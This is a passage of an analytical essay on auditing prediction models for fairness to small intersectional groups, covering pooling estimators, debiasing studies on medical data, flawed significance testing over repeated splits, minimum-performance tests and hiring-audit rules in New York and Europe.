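Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023) also borrow data from other groups, using patients' medical details. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* estimates a counterfactual false negative rate (FNR), the share of patients the model misses among those who would have a bad outcome without treatment. Ordinary error rates can mislead when a model guides treatment, because a correct flag looks like a false alarm in the records if the patient is treated and recovers.

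Their earlier method, from *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2023), used only a group's untreated patients who had the bad outcome, with extra weight on those who had been likely to get treatment. The new method starts from a different expression for the same rate:

group's FNR = overall FNR × (group's share of missed positive cases)/(group's share of all positive cases)

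This is a form of Bayes' rule and adds no information by itself. At the hospital, Black women account for none of the 356 missed cases, so their FNR is still zero. The method gains information by replacing counts with predicted risks. The model did not flag 975 Black women. If their symptoms and test results imply an average risk of 0.2%, the method counts about two expected misses instead of the zero in the records.

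Such predictions rely on other groups' outcomes, which requires the strong assumption that, among patients with the same recorded details, group membership makes no difference to the risk of a bad outcome without treatment. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' diabetes data would violate this assumption if the records held only age and body mass index, because patients with the same values for both still differed in risk by race. If an illness presented differently in Black women, the assumption would remove the difference that an audit should find. Wastvedt and colleagues report that their estimates were robust in simulations that violated the assumption, but those simulations cover only the violations they chose. The method also assumes that the records contain everything that affected both treatment and outcome, and that every kind of patient had some chance of going untreated.

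The method can also use external records that contain medical details and group membership but no outcomes or predictions. These records help estimate how likely a patient with given medical details is to belong to each group. The method sets the weight of the external records by testing how well they predict group membership in the main data.

Wastvedt and colleagues applied this to a model that a Midwestern health system used to help decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a dedicated hospital. They had 3,649 patients for the evaluation and 8,449 external records. The external records received a weight of 0.4%, so they added almost nothing. Borrowing within the main data helped more, substantially narrowing the interval for Black patients even though the model had missed only 11 of them.

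About 55 patients were American Indian or Alaska Native. The earlier method estimated their FNR at 100%, with no interval. The new method gave a more plausible estimate, but its interval ran from 0% to 100%. The application compared groups only by race and ethnicity, so it did not test the method on intersections such as race and gender.

### Finding more positive cases

Borrowing cannot replace data on the group itself, and a hospital can sometimes collect more of that data without reviewing every record. Suppose the hospital has records for another 10,000 Black women but has not checked which of them needed care. Unknown to the hospital, 50 did, and the model flagged 250 women, including 35 of those 50. Reviewing every record would give an estimate of the FNR with a standard error of about 6 points. The hospital could instead review all 250 flagged women and a random fifth of the others.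 It would expect to find three missed cases and would count each one as five. The standard error would rise to about 13 points, but the hospital would review less than a quarter of the records.

Oversampling women with worrying symptoms would find missed cases faster, but the auditor would then have to weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. Otherwise, obvious cases, which the model finds more easily, would be overrepresented and the estimated FNR would be too low. A hospital that reviewed only women the model had flagged would find no misses, even if the model had missed many cases.

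The hospital could also add cases by collecting data on new patients for longer. After four years at the same rate, it would have about 20 positive cases among Black women, and if the model missed none of them, the exact interval for its miss rate would be 0% to 17%. This works only if the patients, the treatments and the model stay much the same. Wastvedt and colleagues had limited data partly because COVID-19 treatment kept changing and the health system used the model only briefly. Following the same women for longer would also add cases, but it would change the question, because a model that predicts who will need care within a year may miss many women whose need arises in the third year.

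Synthetic records are much weaker evidence. SMOTE, a common technique, creates them by interpolating between similar real records. If the hospital used it to turn five positive cases into 100 and the model found them all, the exact interval for the miss rate would shrink to 0% to 4%, even though nobody had observed another patient. A more elaborate generator could learn from other groups' records, but that is partial pooling with assumptions that are harder to inspect. Wang and colleagues also raise the ethical concern that some artificial faces of underrepresented groups can resemble blackface, though they note that collecting more real data from those groups can be exploitative too.

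### What pooling can hide

An additive model can describe Black women only through what they share with White women and Black men, a limit Crenshaw criticised in the courts. Partial pooling pulls estimates towards such a model when data are sparse. The empirical Bayes formula that gave Black women an FNR of 27% would have given only 37% if the classifier had missed all five of their positive cases.

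The table shows this trade-off for five positive cases and a prior of 30% weighted as ten cases. The typical error is the root-mean-square error over many samples.

| True FNR for Black women | Typical error, observed rate | Average pooled estimate | Typical error, pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 points | 23% | 14 points |
| 30% | 20 points | 30% | 7 points |
| 60% | 22 points | 40% | 21 points |
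| 80% | 18 points | 47% | 34 points |

Pooling greatly improves the estimate for Black women when their false negative rate (FNR) is close to everyone else's. Even if their true FNR is 60%, the pooled estimate is no further off on average than the observed rate. But the pooled estimate can never exceed 53%, so it is too low in every sample, whereas the observed rate is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Average error, the usual measure in tests of these methods, does not distinguish consistent underestimates from errors in both directions.

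Mahendran and colleagues' simulations show how large such a bias can be. With 5,000 people and an outcome that affected 15% of them on average, MAIHDA reduced the standard deviation of a typical group's estimate from 7.7 percentage points to 1.5. But for one of the 192 groups, the estimate was 11.7 points too low on average. Mahendran and colleagues describe shrinkage as protection against identifying intersectional effects on limited evidence, but it also makes real effects harder to identify.

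Borrowing from a more similar group reduces the bias. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of educational assessments, found that heavy pooling increased the error in very small groups when the borrowed data came from a dissimilar source.

Wang and colleagues studied when groups are similar enough to combine for training. They trained each model on a single group, using the same number of people from each group, and tested every model on Black women. The table shows each model's AUC, the percent chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

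| Prediction task | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 | 77 | 75 | 76 |
| Public insurance coverage | 74 | 71 | 73 | 72 |
| Travel time to work | 67 | 63 | 64 | 59 |

For income, any group's data worked about equally well. For the other two tasks, Black women's own data worked best, so Wang and colleagues tried the best mixture of data from Black men and White women. On insurance coverage, the mixture did nearly as well as data that included Black women. On travel time it did worse, which suggests a pattern specific to Black women, although the results were noisy. These results support combining related groups for some tasks but not others, and an auditor can't tell which without testing. The test needs many Black women with known outcomes, so it is least useful when data on them is scarce, which is when pooling is most tempting.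 Wang and colleagues also warn that relying too much on patterns shared between groups can defeat the purpose of intersectional analysis.

Defenders of pooling reply that an interaction term lets a distinct effect emerge as data accumulate, and the arithmetic supports them. If Black women's true FNR is 60%, the same prior gives an average estimate of 50% with 20 positive cases and 57% with 100. Pooling also did not erase subgroup differences in *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025), which used data from physics courses. For 15 of 19 Asian subgroups, its MAIHDA model gave a probability above 95% that the subgroup differed from the combined Asian category on the final test. Some of these differences may reflect timing, because the researchers recorded only the combined category before 2022 and the subgroups afterwards.

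The reply helps the hospital less, since it would need about 20,000 Black women to have 100 positive cases at its current base rate. Researchers also disagree about what the deviations in these models mean. *Understanding unequal ageing* describes an exchange in which Lizotte and colleagues disputed what MAIHDA reveals about intersectional disadvantage, and Evans and colleagues called the concerns unfounded.

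An analysis can also suggest an interaction when the evidence is weak. Herlihy and colleagues analysed five commercial speech-recognition systems using 4,282 recordings of Black and White speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, the data supported an interaction between race and gender. But the recordings came from only 105 people, and when they averaged each person's results first, the separate effects of race and gender explained the differences well. They conclude that the harms were additive as far as the data could show, but that an interaction might still exist.

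An auditor who pools data across groups should publish the raw counts beside the estimate. At the hospital, 0 misses in 5 cases and 5 misses in 5 cases can produce empirical Bayes estimates only ten percentage points apart. A reader who sees only the estimate could not tell that the model had missed every Black woman who needed care.

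## What intersectional constraints achieved in medical data

Pooling can improve an estimate of a group's FNR, but it doesn't change which patients the model misses. Three recent studies used health-care data to test whether constraints and similar methods change that. The most informative is *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025), because it compares protecting single attributes with protecting their intersections and reports results for very small groups.

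### Predicting emergency admissions

After an emergency department decides to admit a patient, the patient may wait hours while staff find a bed. Lett and colleagues trained models to predict admission early in the visit, so that the search could start before the physician decides. A positive case is a visit that ended in admission. If the model misses one, the search starts later, or staff who rely on the prediction may wrongly send the patient home.

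The adult data cover 160,016 visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019, of which 29.5% ended in admission. The pediatric data cover 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital in the summer of 2019, of which 16.3% ended in admission. The sparse groups in the adult data are American Indian or Alaska Native women, with 70 admissions, and men, with 82, according to the supplement by Lett and colleagues. Black women are not a sparse group in these data, with 3,124 admissions.

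Admission is a doctor's decision, so it is an imperfect record of who needed a bed. In the adult data, 11% of Black women's visits ended in admission, compared with 36% of White women's. Age and illness may explain much of that difference, but *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) found that men were more likely than women to be admitted even after adjustment for vital signs and diagnoses. If doctors sent home some women who needed a bed, those women are recorded as negative cases, and the FNR is calculated without them.

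### Minimizing the worst group's FNR

Lett and colleagues tested two methods separately. The first was multicalibration, which corrects a trained model's risk estimates group by group. They set the permitted calibration error at 0.01 and exempted groups that made up less than 0.1% of the sample. They trained on half of the adult data, where 0.1% is 80 visits. American Indian or Alaska Native men had about 85, so the method only just covered them.

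The supplement shows why a minimum group size is useful. When Lett and colleagues made both the permitted error and the minimum very small, the method corrected every group in the training data, but the corrections did not fully carry over to the test data. However, the minimum counts visits rather than admissions. In half of the pediatric data, it is about 11 visits, which would include about one positive case at a 10% admission rate.

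The second method, fairness-oriented multiobjective optimization (FOMO), changes how much weight each patient gets in training. It searches for models that do well on two goals:

- a low FNR for whichever group has the highest one
- high balanced accuracy for patients overall

The search produces a range of models, and the method picks a compromise among them. In the intersectional version, the weight for Black women can differ from what the separate weights for Black patients and for women would imply.

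Lett and colleagues minimized the highest FNR instead of requiring equal rates because they assumed that wrongly sending a patient home does more harm than wrongly predicting an admission, and because they wanted to avoid leveling down. Balanced accuracy penalizes flagging everyone, which would minimize the FNR but add to overcrowding.

Like a cap on each group's FNR, this objective would not penalize the invented hospital's model for its results on Black women, because the model misses none of the five who need care. But if it missed two of them, Black women would become the worst group, and training would then prioritize that group because of two patients.

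### Average results

For each dataset and method, Lett and colleagues randomly split the data 100 times, training on one part and testing on the other. They compared models with no debiasing, models that protected race and gender as separate attributes (marginal debiasing), and models that protected their intersections. In the pediatric data, ethnicity was a third attribute. The table gives test-data averages across intersectional groups.

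| | No debiasing | Marginal | Intersectional |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNR, adults | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |
| Calibration error, adults | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Calibration error, children | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |

In the pediatric data, intersectional debiasing reduced the average false negative rate from 10.8% to 10.2%. Protecting race alone helped intersectional groups more than protecting gender alone, and protecting the combination of the two helped most.

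Intersectional debiasing produced small gains on the test data. It lowered the adult FNR by 0.7 percentage points compared with marginal debiasing. If that gain were spread evenly over all 47,283 admissions, about 330 more patients would be flagged early in nine years. Calibration improved more, but the average error was still over six times the 0.01 limit that the method aimed for.

Overall discrimination hardly changed, with the AUROC (another name for the AUC) staying within 0.01 of its original value. But in the pediatric data, FOMO reduced the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.67 to 0.64. This measure puts more emphasis on whether flags are correct.

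A stable AUROC doesn't rule out an increase in false positives. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it stays the same if the model flags more of them without changing the ranking. Lett and colleagues do not report FPRs for the different versions, and some of the reduction in FNRs from the original model could have come from flagging more patients, which would also produce more false positives. The comparison between marginal and intersectional debiasing is less vulnerable to this problem because both versions were designed to lower FNRs.

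### The smallest groups

Lett and colleagues report that intersectional debiasing significantly reduced the false negative rate, compared with marginal debiasing, in four adult groups and one pediatric group. It did not significantly reduce the rate for Black women, although the calibration error for this group fell from 0.102 to 0.089.

How much evidence stands behind each reduction depends on the number of admissions. When two models make predictions for the same patients, only the patients on whom they disagree can show which is better. The standard error of the difference in FNR is roughly

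√(share of positive cases on which the models disagree/number of positive cases)

The last column of the table assumes that the models disagree on 5% of admissions.

| Group | Admissions | FNR, marginal | FNR, intersectional | Reduction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 18,147 | 16.1% | 15.3% | 0.8 points | 0.2 points |
| Asian women | 1,043 | 15.0% | 14.4% | 0.6 points | 0.7 points |
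| Asian men | 1,032 | 20.5% | 19.2% | 1.3 points | 0.7 points |
| American Indian or Alaska Native men | 82 | 21.8% | 20.6% | 1.2 points | 2.5 points |
| American Indian or Alaska Native boys, non-Hispanic | 10 | 13.4% | 10.3% | 3.1 points | 7.1 points |

The reduction for White women is large compared with its standard error and would remain so if the models disagreed four times as often. For the last two groups, the reduction is less than half its standard error. Among the 82 admissions of American Indian or Alaska Native men, a reduction of 1.2 points amounts to one patient. To save computing time, Lett and colleagues trained the adult FOMO models on only a tenth of the data, so each model learned from about eight of those admissions.

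The boys' result is the most striking. American Indian or Alaska Native children had 11 admissions in 28 visits, and ten of those admissions were boys. The reported intervals for the boys' FNR, 0% to 31.7% before and 0% to 29.3% after, overlap almost completely, yet the P value for the difference is .02. The boys also made up only 0.09% of visits, although Lett and colleagues say they considered only groups of at least 0.1%.

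Ten admissions can't produce a P value of .02 on their own. At an FNR of 13.4%, the marginal model misses one or two of the ten boys. Even if the intersectional model found two more boys and missed none that the marginal model found, an exact test would give a P value of .50. A P value below .05 would require at least six boys to change from missed to found, with none changing the other way. With an improvement of 3.1 points, that would take roughly 190 admissions.

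### A hundred splits of the same patients

The small P value comes from the 100 splits. Lett and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works here as follows:

1. In each split, subtract one version's FNR from the other's.
2. Discard the splits with no difference, and rank the rest by the size of the difference.
3. Compare the total rank of the splits that favour one version with the total for the other.

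The test treats the 100 differences as independent observations, but they all come from the same ten admissions. Because the splits kept outcome, gender and race in proportion, each test set contained about five of the boys.

A single boy could produce a result like this. Suppose the two models give the same results for the other nine boys, but whenever this boy is in the test set, the marginal model misses him and the intersectional model finds him a third of the time. He is in the test set in about 50 of the 100 splits, so about 17 splits show an improvement of 20 points and the rest show none. The average improvement is about 3.4 points, close to the reported figure. Since all 17 differences favour the intersectional model, the P value is below .0001. Using 1,000 splits would make the P value far smaller without adding any patients.

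Dietterich (1998) found that a paired t test over several random splits often detects differences that don't exist, and concluded that researchers should never use it. The signed-rank test makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the data, but it still assumes that observations are independent.

In *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues showed that repeatedly comparing two models on the same data can make their difference in accuracy appear statistically significant. They trained a classifier on brain scans and made two altered copies, adding random numbers to the coefficients of one and subtracting the same numbers from those of the other, so that neither had a built-in advantage. They compared the copies by cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. In the largest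 of their three datasets, running cross-validation ten times instead of once raised the share of comparisons with a significant t test result by 49 percentage points on average. A corrected t test reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Confidence intervals have the same weakness. Vanwinckelen and Blockeel (2012), in *On Estimating Model Accuracy with Repeated Cross-Validation*, drew samples of 200 or 1,000 records from nine large datasets, so they could check each estimate against the model's accuracy on the remaining records. Using two learning methods gave them 36 intervals for each number of repetitions. After a single cross-validation, 29 of the 36 nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy. After ten repetitions 11 did, and after 30 seven did. Repetition narrowed each interval around the average result for its sample, which often differed from the accuracy on new cases.

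The tests in Lett and colleagues' study therefore show only that intersectional debiasing tended to give lower FNRs than marginal debiasing over random splits of these records. This helps judge whether one lucky split explains the result. A claim about new patients needs uncertainty estimates that reflect the number of patients. On that basis, the evidence is good for White women and suggestive for Asian men, and there is almost none for the ten boys.

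A better analysis of the same data would average each patient's results over the splits before comparing patients. It would also put all of a patient's visits in either the training data or the test data. The adult data contain 1.8 visits per patient, and Lett and colleagues do not describe any step that stopped one person's visits from appearing in both.

### Ten large groups in an Irish dataset

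In *Intersectional Fairness in Healthcare AI*, Kennedy, Farayola and colleagues (2025) used 376,357 member records from an Irish healthcare organization to predict "detractors", members who would report being dissatisfied. They avoided tiny groups by combining race, gender and age into ten groups and merging rare combinations into "Other". Every group had at least 9,217 records, but the results do not list Black women under 65 or Asian women of any age separately.

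The study tested three methods, alone and in combination: adjusting the input data to make them less dependent on group membership, the reductions approach, and Hardt and colleagues' post-processing. The table shows the equal opportunity difference for Asian men aged 65 or over, the group with the largest gap. This difference is presumably the group's TPR minus that of White men aged 65 or over.

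| Method | Difference for Asian men 65+ |
|---|---|
| No intervention | −55 points |
| Adjusted inputs | −49 points |
| Post-processing | −53 points |
| Reductions approach | 0 points |
| Reductions approach and post-processing | −1 point |
| All three | −15 points |

The reductions approach closed nearly the whole gap and kept 93% of the original F1 score, which combines the TPR and the PPV. Adding more methods didn't reliably help. Post-processing alone achieved surprisingly little, given that its purpose is to equalize error rates. This may be because Kennedy and colleagues treated all the other groups as "unprivileged". If the software compared White men with everyone else combined, it could have equalized the combined rate and still left Asian men far behind.

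The published figures also conflict. Without intervention, the model's TPR was 46% for both White women and Asian men aged 65 or over. The difference from White men was −1 point for the women, which implies a TPR of 47% for White men, but −55 points for the Asian men, which implies an impossible 101%. The TPR and difference columns can't both describe how often the model found detractors, so the gaps in the table are uncertain evidence about FNRs.

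Even if the figures were right, we could learn little from them about sparse groups. The reported accuracy and TPRs suggest that about one member in ten was a detractor, so even the smallest group would have had around 900 positive cases. Only the tenth of the data reserved for testing post-processing is close to sparse, with about 90 positive cases from that group, and that would be enough to estimate an FNR to within ten percentage points. Kennedy and colleagues tested the other methods on a different part of the data and acknowledge that this makes the comparison less direct. They also warn that estimates for underrepresented groups may be unstable.

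### Worst-group training on medical images

Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, also focus on the worst-served group, but they choose it afresh at every training step. For each batch of 64 images, their method

1. finds the group whose positive cases have the lowest average predicted probability, and the group whose negative cases have the highest;
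2. adds a penalty if the lowest-scoring positive cases in the first group score below the highest-scoring negative cases in the whole batch;
3. adds a similar penalty if the highest-scoring negative cases in the second group score above the lowest-scoring positive cases in the batch.

The penalties push the model towards better separation of positive and negative cases, and neither requires it to do worse for a group with no misses.

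Kurian and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 eye scans, 52% of them showing glaucoma, and on 82,282 chest X-rays, where each of three conditions appeared in 20% to 25% of images. They measured disparity as

1 − ½ × (lowest TPR/highest TPR + lowest FPR/highest FPR)

and averaged it over age, race and sex. It fell from 0.354 to 0.226 on the eye scans and from 0.254 to 0.127 on the X-rays, lower than with any of the five other fairness methods they tried. The AUROC fell by less than 0.01 on both. On the eye scans, either penalty alone achieved most of the reduction.

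These results are encouraging for large groups defined by one attribute. The X-rays include 37,310 images of women, so a condition with a 20% base rate would have about 7,500 positive cases among them. Kurian and colleagues suggest that the method also helps intersectional groups, because the low-scoring patients it targets may belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. However, they report no error rates for intersections, and their disparity measure can't show whether any of the improvement came from leveling down.

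Choosing the worst group within each batch would work poorly for groups with few positive cases. In the eye-scan data, a batch contains about 11 glaucoma cases from each of three equally large racial groups, which is enough for a rough average. At the invented hospital, few batches would include any of the five Black women who need care, and those that did would almost always include just one. Whether Black women counted as the worst-served group would then depend on her score alone.

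## Deciding about groups too small to judge

The hospital still has to decide whether to use its model, although a useful estimate of how well it works for Black women could be years away.

### Dropping, merging, reporting or waiting

One option is to leave Black women out of the check. The model would then pass at a five-point tolerance, with no burden on the hospital. But if the model works badly for Black women, they bear all the harm, and the result of the check would give nobody a reason to investigate.

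The hospital could instead merge Black women with Black men or with White women, which brings back the marginal rates. Those rates are fairly precise, but they mostly describe people who aren't Black women. Merging makes sense if the model works the same way for both groups, but the hospital can't check that.

Some merging is unavoidable because there is no natural point to stop dividing people. Wu and colleagues give the example of a survey with six religions, seven races, 20 countries of origin and three sexual orientations, which makes 2,520 combinations. They see no adequate moral reason for ignoring intersections, but also no clear rule for where to stop. Choosing a comparison group also requires judgment. In their Fairlearn tutorial, Wang and colleagues compare Black men with White men, but note that Black women would be a better reference group for studying the effect of gender.

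A third option is to report "5 of 5 found, 95% interval 48% to 100%" and let readers draw their own conclusions. This takes little work and is open about the uncertainty, though publishing results for so few patients could make them identifiable. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) recommends publishing intersectional gaps beside every single-attribute gap, since an improvement on one attribute can hide a decline at an intersection. Reporting the interval doesn't settle whether the hospital should keep using the model, and if it does, Black women still bear the risk.

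Withholding approval harms everyone the model would help. The model finds 969 of the 1,325 patients who need care. If doctors working without it would find 800, then 169 more patients go without care while the hospital waits for better evidence, and some of them may be Black women. The most important question for Black women is whether the model serves them better than doctors do now, and the hospital has only five cases for that comparison too.

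### The optimist and the pessimist

Himmelreich and colleagues propose two tests of whether every group reaches a minimum level of performance, c. In one, the optimist presumes that every group does and rejects the model only if the data show otherwise. In the other, the pessimist presumes that some group falls short and approves the model only if the data show that every group reaches c.

For TPRs, both tests use the same two bounds:

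TPR ± 1.64 × √[TPR × (1 − TPR)/positive cases]

The optimist compares c with the upper bound, and the pessimist with the lower bound. The factor of 1.64 gives each bound about 95% confidence on its own.

| Group | Positive cases found | TPR | Pessimist's bound | Optimist's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 600 of 800 | 75% | 72% | 78% |
| White women | 280 of 400 | 70% | 66% | 74% |
| Black men | 84 of 120 | 70% | 63% | 77% |
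| Black women | 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The lowest bound in each column is the model's score, so the model is "fair up to" 74% for the optimist and 63% for the pessimist. Both approve it if the minimum is 60%, but only the optimist does if the minimum is 70%.

The last row is wrong for the same reason that the Wald interval fails at zero misses. The pessimistic rule is meant to be cautious, yet it sets the lower bound on TPR at 100% from only five patients. The exact one-sided lower bound is 55%, the TPR at which the model would have a 5% chance of finding all five. Using this bound lowers the pessimistic score from 63% to 55%, so the model fails a 60% minimum solely because of the lower bound for Black women.

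With exact bounds, the optimistic test can pass a model that works poorly for a sparse group, while the pessimistic test can fail to approve one that works well. If the minimum TPR is 70%, the optimistic test rejects the model only if it misses at least four of the five positive cases among Black women. A model with a true TPR of 40% for this group would still pass 66% of the time. If the minimum is 60%, the pessimistic test can't approve the model even if it catches all five cases. For an 80% chance of approval at that minimum, a model with a true TPR of 70% would need about 150 positive cases, which would require the hospital to have data on about 30,000 Black women.

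Himmelreich and colleagues' own results show how much the pessimist's score depends on tiny groups. They calculated both scores for accuracy on 18 standard datasets. Groups of 12 people or fewer determined the pessimist's score on six of them. One of these groups was a single Hawaiian girl, and the formula gave an impossible −11%. The smallest group to determine an optimist's score had 27 members.

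A test that presumes a model is fair unless some group fails needs a correction for multiple testing, because each extra group is another chance to reject a good model. A test that presumes a model is unfair unless every group passes doesn't need this correction, because a bad model can pass only if the group it treats unfairly also passes. However, good models rarely pass this second test when there are many groups. If each of 20 independent groups has an 80% chance of passing, all 20 pass about 1% of the time.

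The optimist could reward a developer for not collecting data, since a group with few cases rarely fails. When Himmelreich and colleagues tested for this by adding data on the group that determined the score, the optimist's score tended to rise because the models improved with more training data. That is reassuring for developers who retrain their models, but a hospital that only gathers more test data for a finished model gets no such improvement, and its upper bounds would usually fall.

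They let the choice between the tests depend on the risks of each application. Putting the burden of proof on the hospital seems right in principle, because the hospital can collect evidence and its patients can't. Applied strictly, though, the pessimistic test would block almost any model used on a population that includes a sparse group. A temporary approval, with a plan to record outcomes, may be a better compromise. If the model found all of the roughly 20 positive cases expected in four years, the exact lower bound on its sensitivity would rise to 86%.

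### Enough or equal

Both tests replace equality with sufficiency, the view that everyone should have enough of something, even if some have more. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended this view in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). The minimum rate constraints of Mittelstadt and colleagues rest on a similar idea, and neither approach gives anyone a reason to pursue equality by making better-off groups worse off.

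Critics, including Paula Casal in *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), object that sufficiency ignores inequality above the minimum. With a minimum of 70%, a model that found 99% of White men who needed care and 71% of Black men would pass, and sufficiency alone would give the hospital no reason to improve it. Sufficiency also doesn't explain where to set the minimum, even though the optimist approves the hospital's model with a minimum of 74% and rejects it with a minimum of 75%.

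The choice of performance measure matters as much as the minimum. Himmelreich and colleagues use accuracy as their example and note that any measure where higher is better would do. But a model that flagged no Black women would be 99.5% accurate for them, because only five in 1,000 need care. The pessimist would certify an accuracy of 99%, although the model missed all five. A minimum TPR, combined with a limit on false alarms, avoids this problem.

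An auditor could require a minimum for every group and also limit the gaps among groups large enough to compare. This seems better than either rule alone, though sparse groups would have less protection than others.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. They must have an independent auditor check the tool every year and must publish a summary. The rules in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) require an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two:

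impact ratio = category's selection rate ÷ highest category's selection rate

For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still publish the category's size and its selection or scoring rate.

A worked example in the notice has 2,571 applicants in 14 intersectional categories. Only Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of 17, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor could exclude this category and two others under the 2% provision, which would leave 0.81 as the lowest ratio. With only 17 applicants, the exact interval for the selection rate runs from 18% to 67%, so the result is equally weak evidence that the tool discriminates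 and that it is fair.

The 2% cutoff has the same flaw as the weight in subgroup fairness. It uses a group's share of the data, but uncertainty depends on the group's size. In a second example, with 168 applicants, the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up just over 2%, so the auditor must include them. With a million applicants, the auditor could exclude a category of 19,999 people. Three of the four men scored above the median, which ties their category for the highest rate. If the fourth had also done so, their 100% rate would have become the benchmark and every other category's ratio would have fallen by a quarter.

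Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, which supports the decision to require more than a check by sex. But the 2% provision often left Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants without a ratio.

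*Null Compliance* (2024) found 386 ratios in 13 audit reports. According to Gerchick and colleagues, a fifth of the ratios had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) argues that the exclusion undermines the law by omitting groups it is meant to protect. The paper overstates its case by calling the exclusion systematic, because the rule permits exclusion but doesn't require it, and keeps the counts public. Still, a job applicant who looks only at the ratios would learn nothing about those groups.

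Missing data on race and sex makes small groups harder still to judge. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants. They calculated how far a group's selection rate could move if all x of the unclassified applicants belonged to it:

selected/(applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x)/(applicants + x)

The notice's first example has 250 unclassified applicants, so the selection rate for Native American or Alaska Native women could be anywhere from 3% to 96%. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that unclassified applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. If they did, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8, compared with 28% if they resembled the classified applicants.

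If an employer has too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the rules allow test data instead. The city has set no standard for statistical significance or for test data, according to the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Gerchick and colleagues found an audit in which the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, so the audit can't show how the tool treats anyone.

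The law doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law has not created an effective auditing regime. Enforcement may improve. The city promised to adopt most of the recommendations from a review by the state comptroller, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

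### The four-fifths guideline

New York's ratios follow the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines treat small numbers more carefully than the city's rules do. Under their four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact, but it may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. If the numbers are too small to be reliable, an agency can consider evidence from a longer period or from the use of the same procedure elsewhere.

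The federal guidelines also have a 2% exemption, and *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) describes the city's exclusion as consistent with it. But the federal 2% is a group's share of the local labor force or the employer's workforce, so an employer can't make a group exempt by attracting few applicants from it.

The guidelines are losing federal support. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that their approach to disparate impact conflicts with Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The government's personnel office then removed references to them from its regulations, effective July 31, as NT Lakis reports in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) also plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. In its agenda,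 the agency projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the agenda states the agency's plans and doesn't change the law.

A separate federal proposal, made by the EEOC (2026) in July, would abolish the EEO-1 report, in which employers count their workers by race and sex. New York City's Local Law 144 takes its categories from that report, so the city might have to write its own categories.

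### Selection rates and error rates

The American rules compare selection rates, which depend on everyone in a group, not only its positive cases. Black women make up 10% of the hospital's patients, so a 2% exclusion would not apply to them, even though they account for 0.4% of the positive cases. The hospital can also measure their selection rate well. The model flags 25 of the 1,000, or 2.5%, with an exact interval from 1.6% to 3.7%.

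If the false positive rate for White men is 10%, the model flags 23% of them, and the impact ratio for Black women is 0.11. That is far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but most of the disparity might reflect the difference in base rates. If the model had missed all five Black women who needed care, the ratio would fall only to 0.09. The model would fail the rule in both cases, so the result wouldn't show whether it finds the Black women who need care.

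Employment auditors have a practical reason to use selection rates. To calculate an FNR, they would need to know which rejected applicants would have done the job well, and employers rarely find out. Because these laws rely on selection rates, they avoid the shortage of positive cases, but a hospital can't use the same approach to estimate FNRs for groups with few positive cases.

### Race data in Europe

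European auditors often have no data on race. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bans processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The AI Act of 2024 adds an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, who may process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not suffice. They must also restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception beyond high-risk systems.

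The exception permits bias checks but doesn't make people disclose their race, and its safeguards make it harder to collect enough positive cases from small groups. Several hospitals could not simply combine their records to get more cases, and a hospital that had to delete its data early could not accumulate cases over the years. These limits protect people whom governments and companies have often harmed with such data, so they may be justified. But they disadvantage small groups in particular, and Himmelreich and colleagues note that Europe has many of them, such as Hungarian Roma, who face discrimination in housing.

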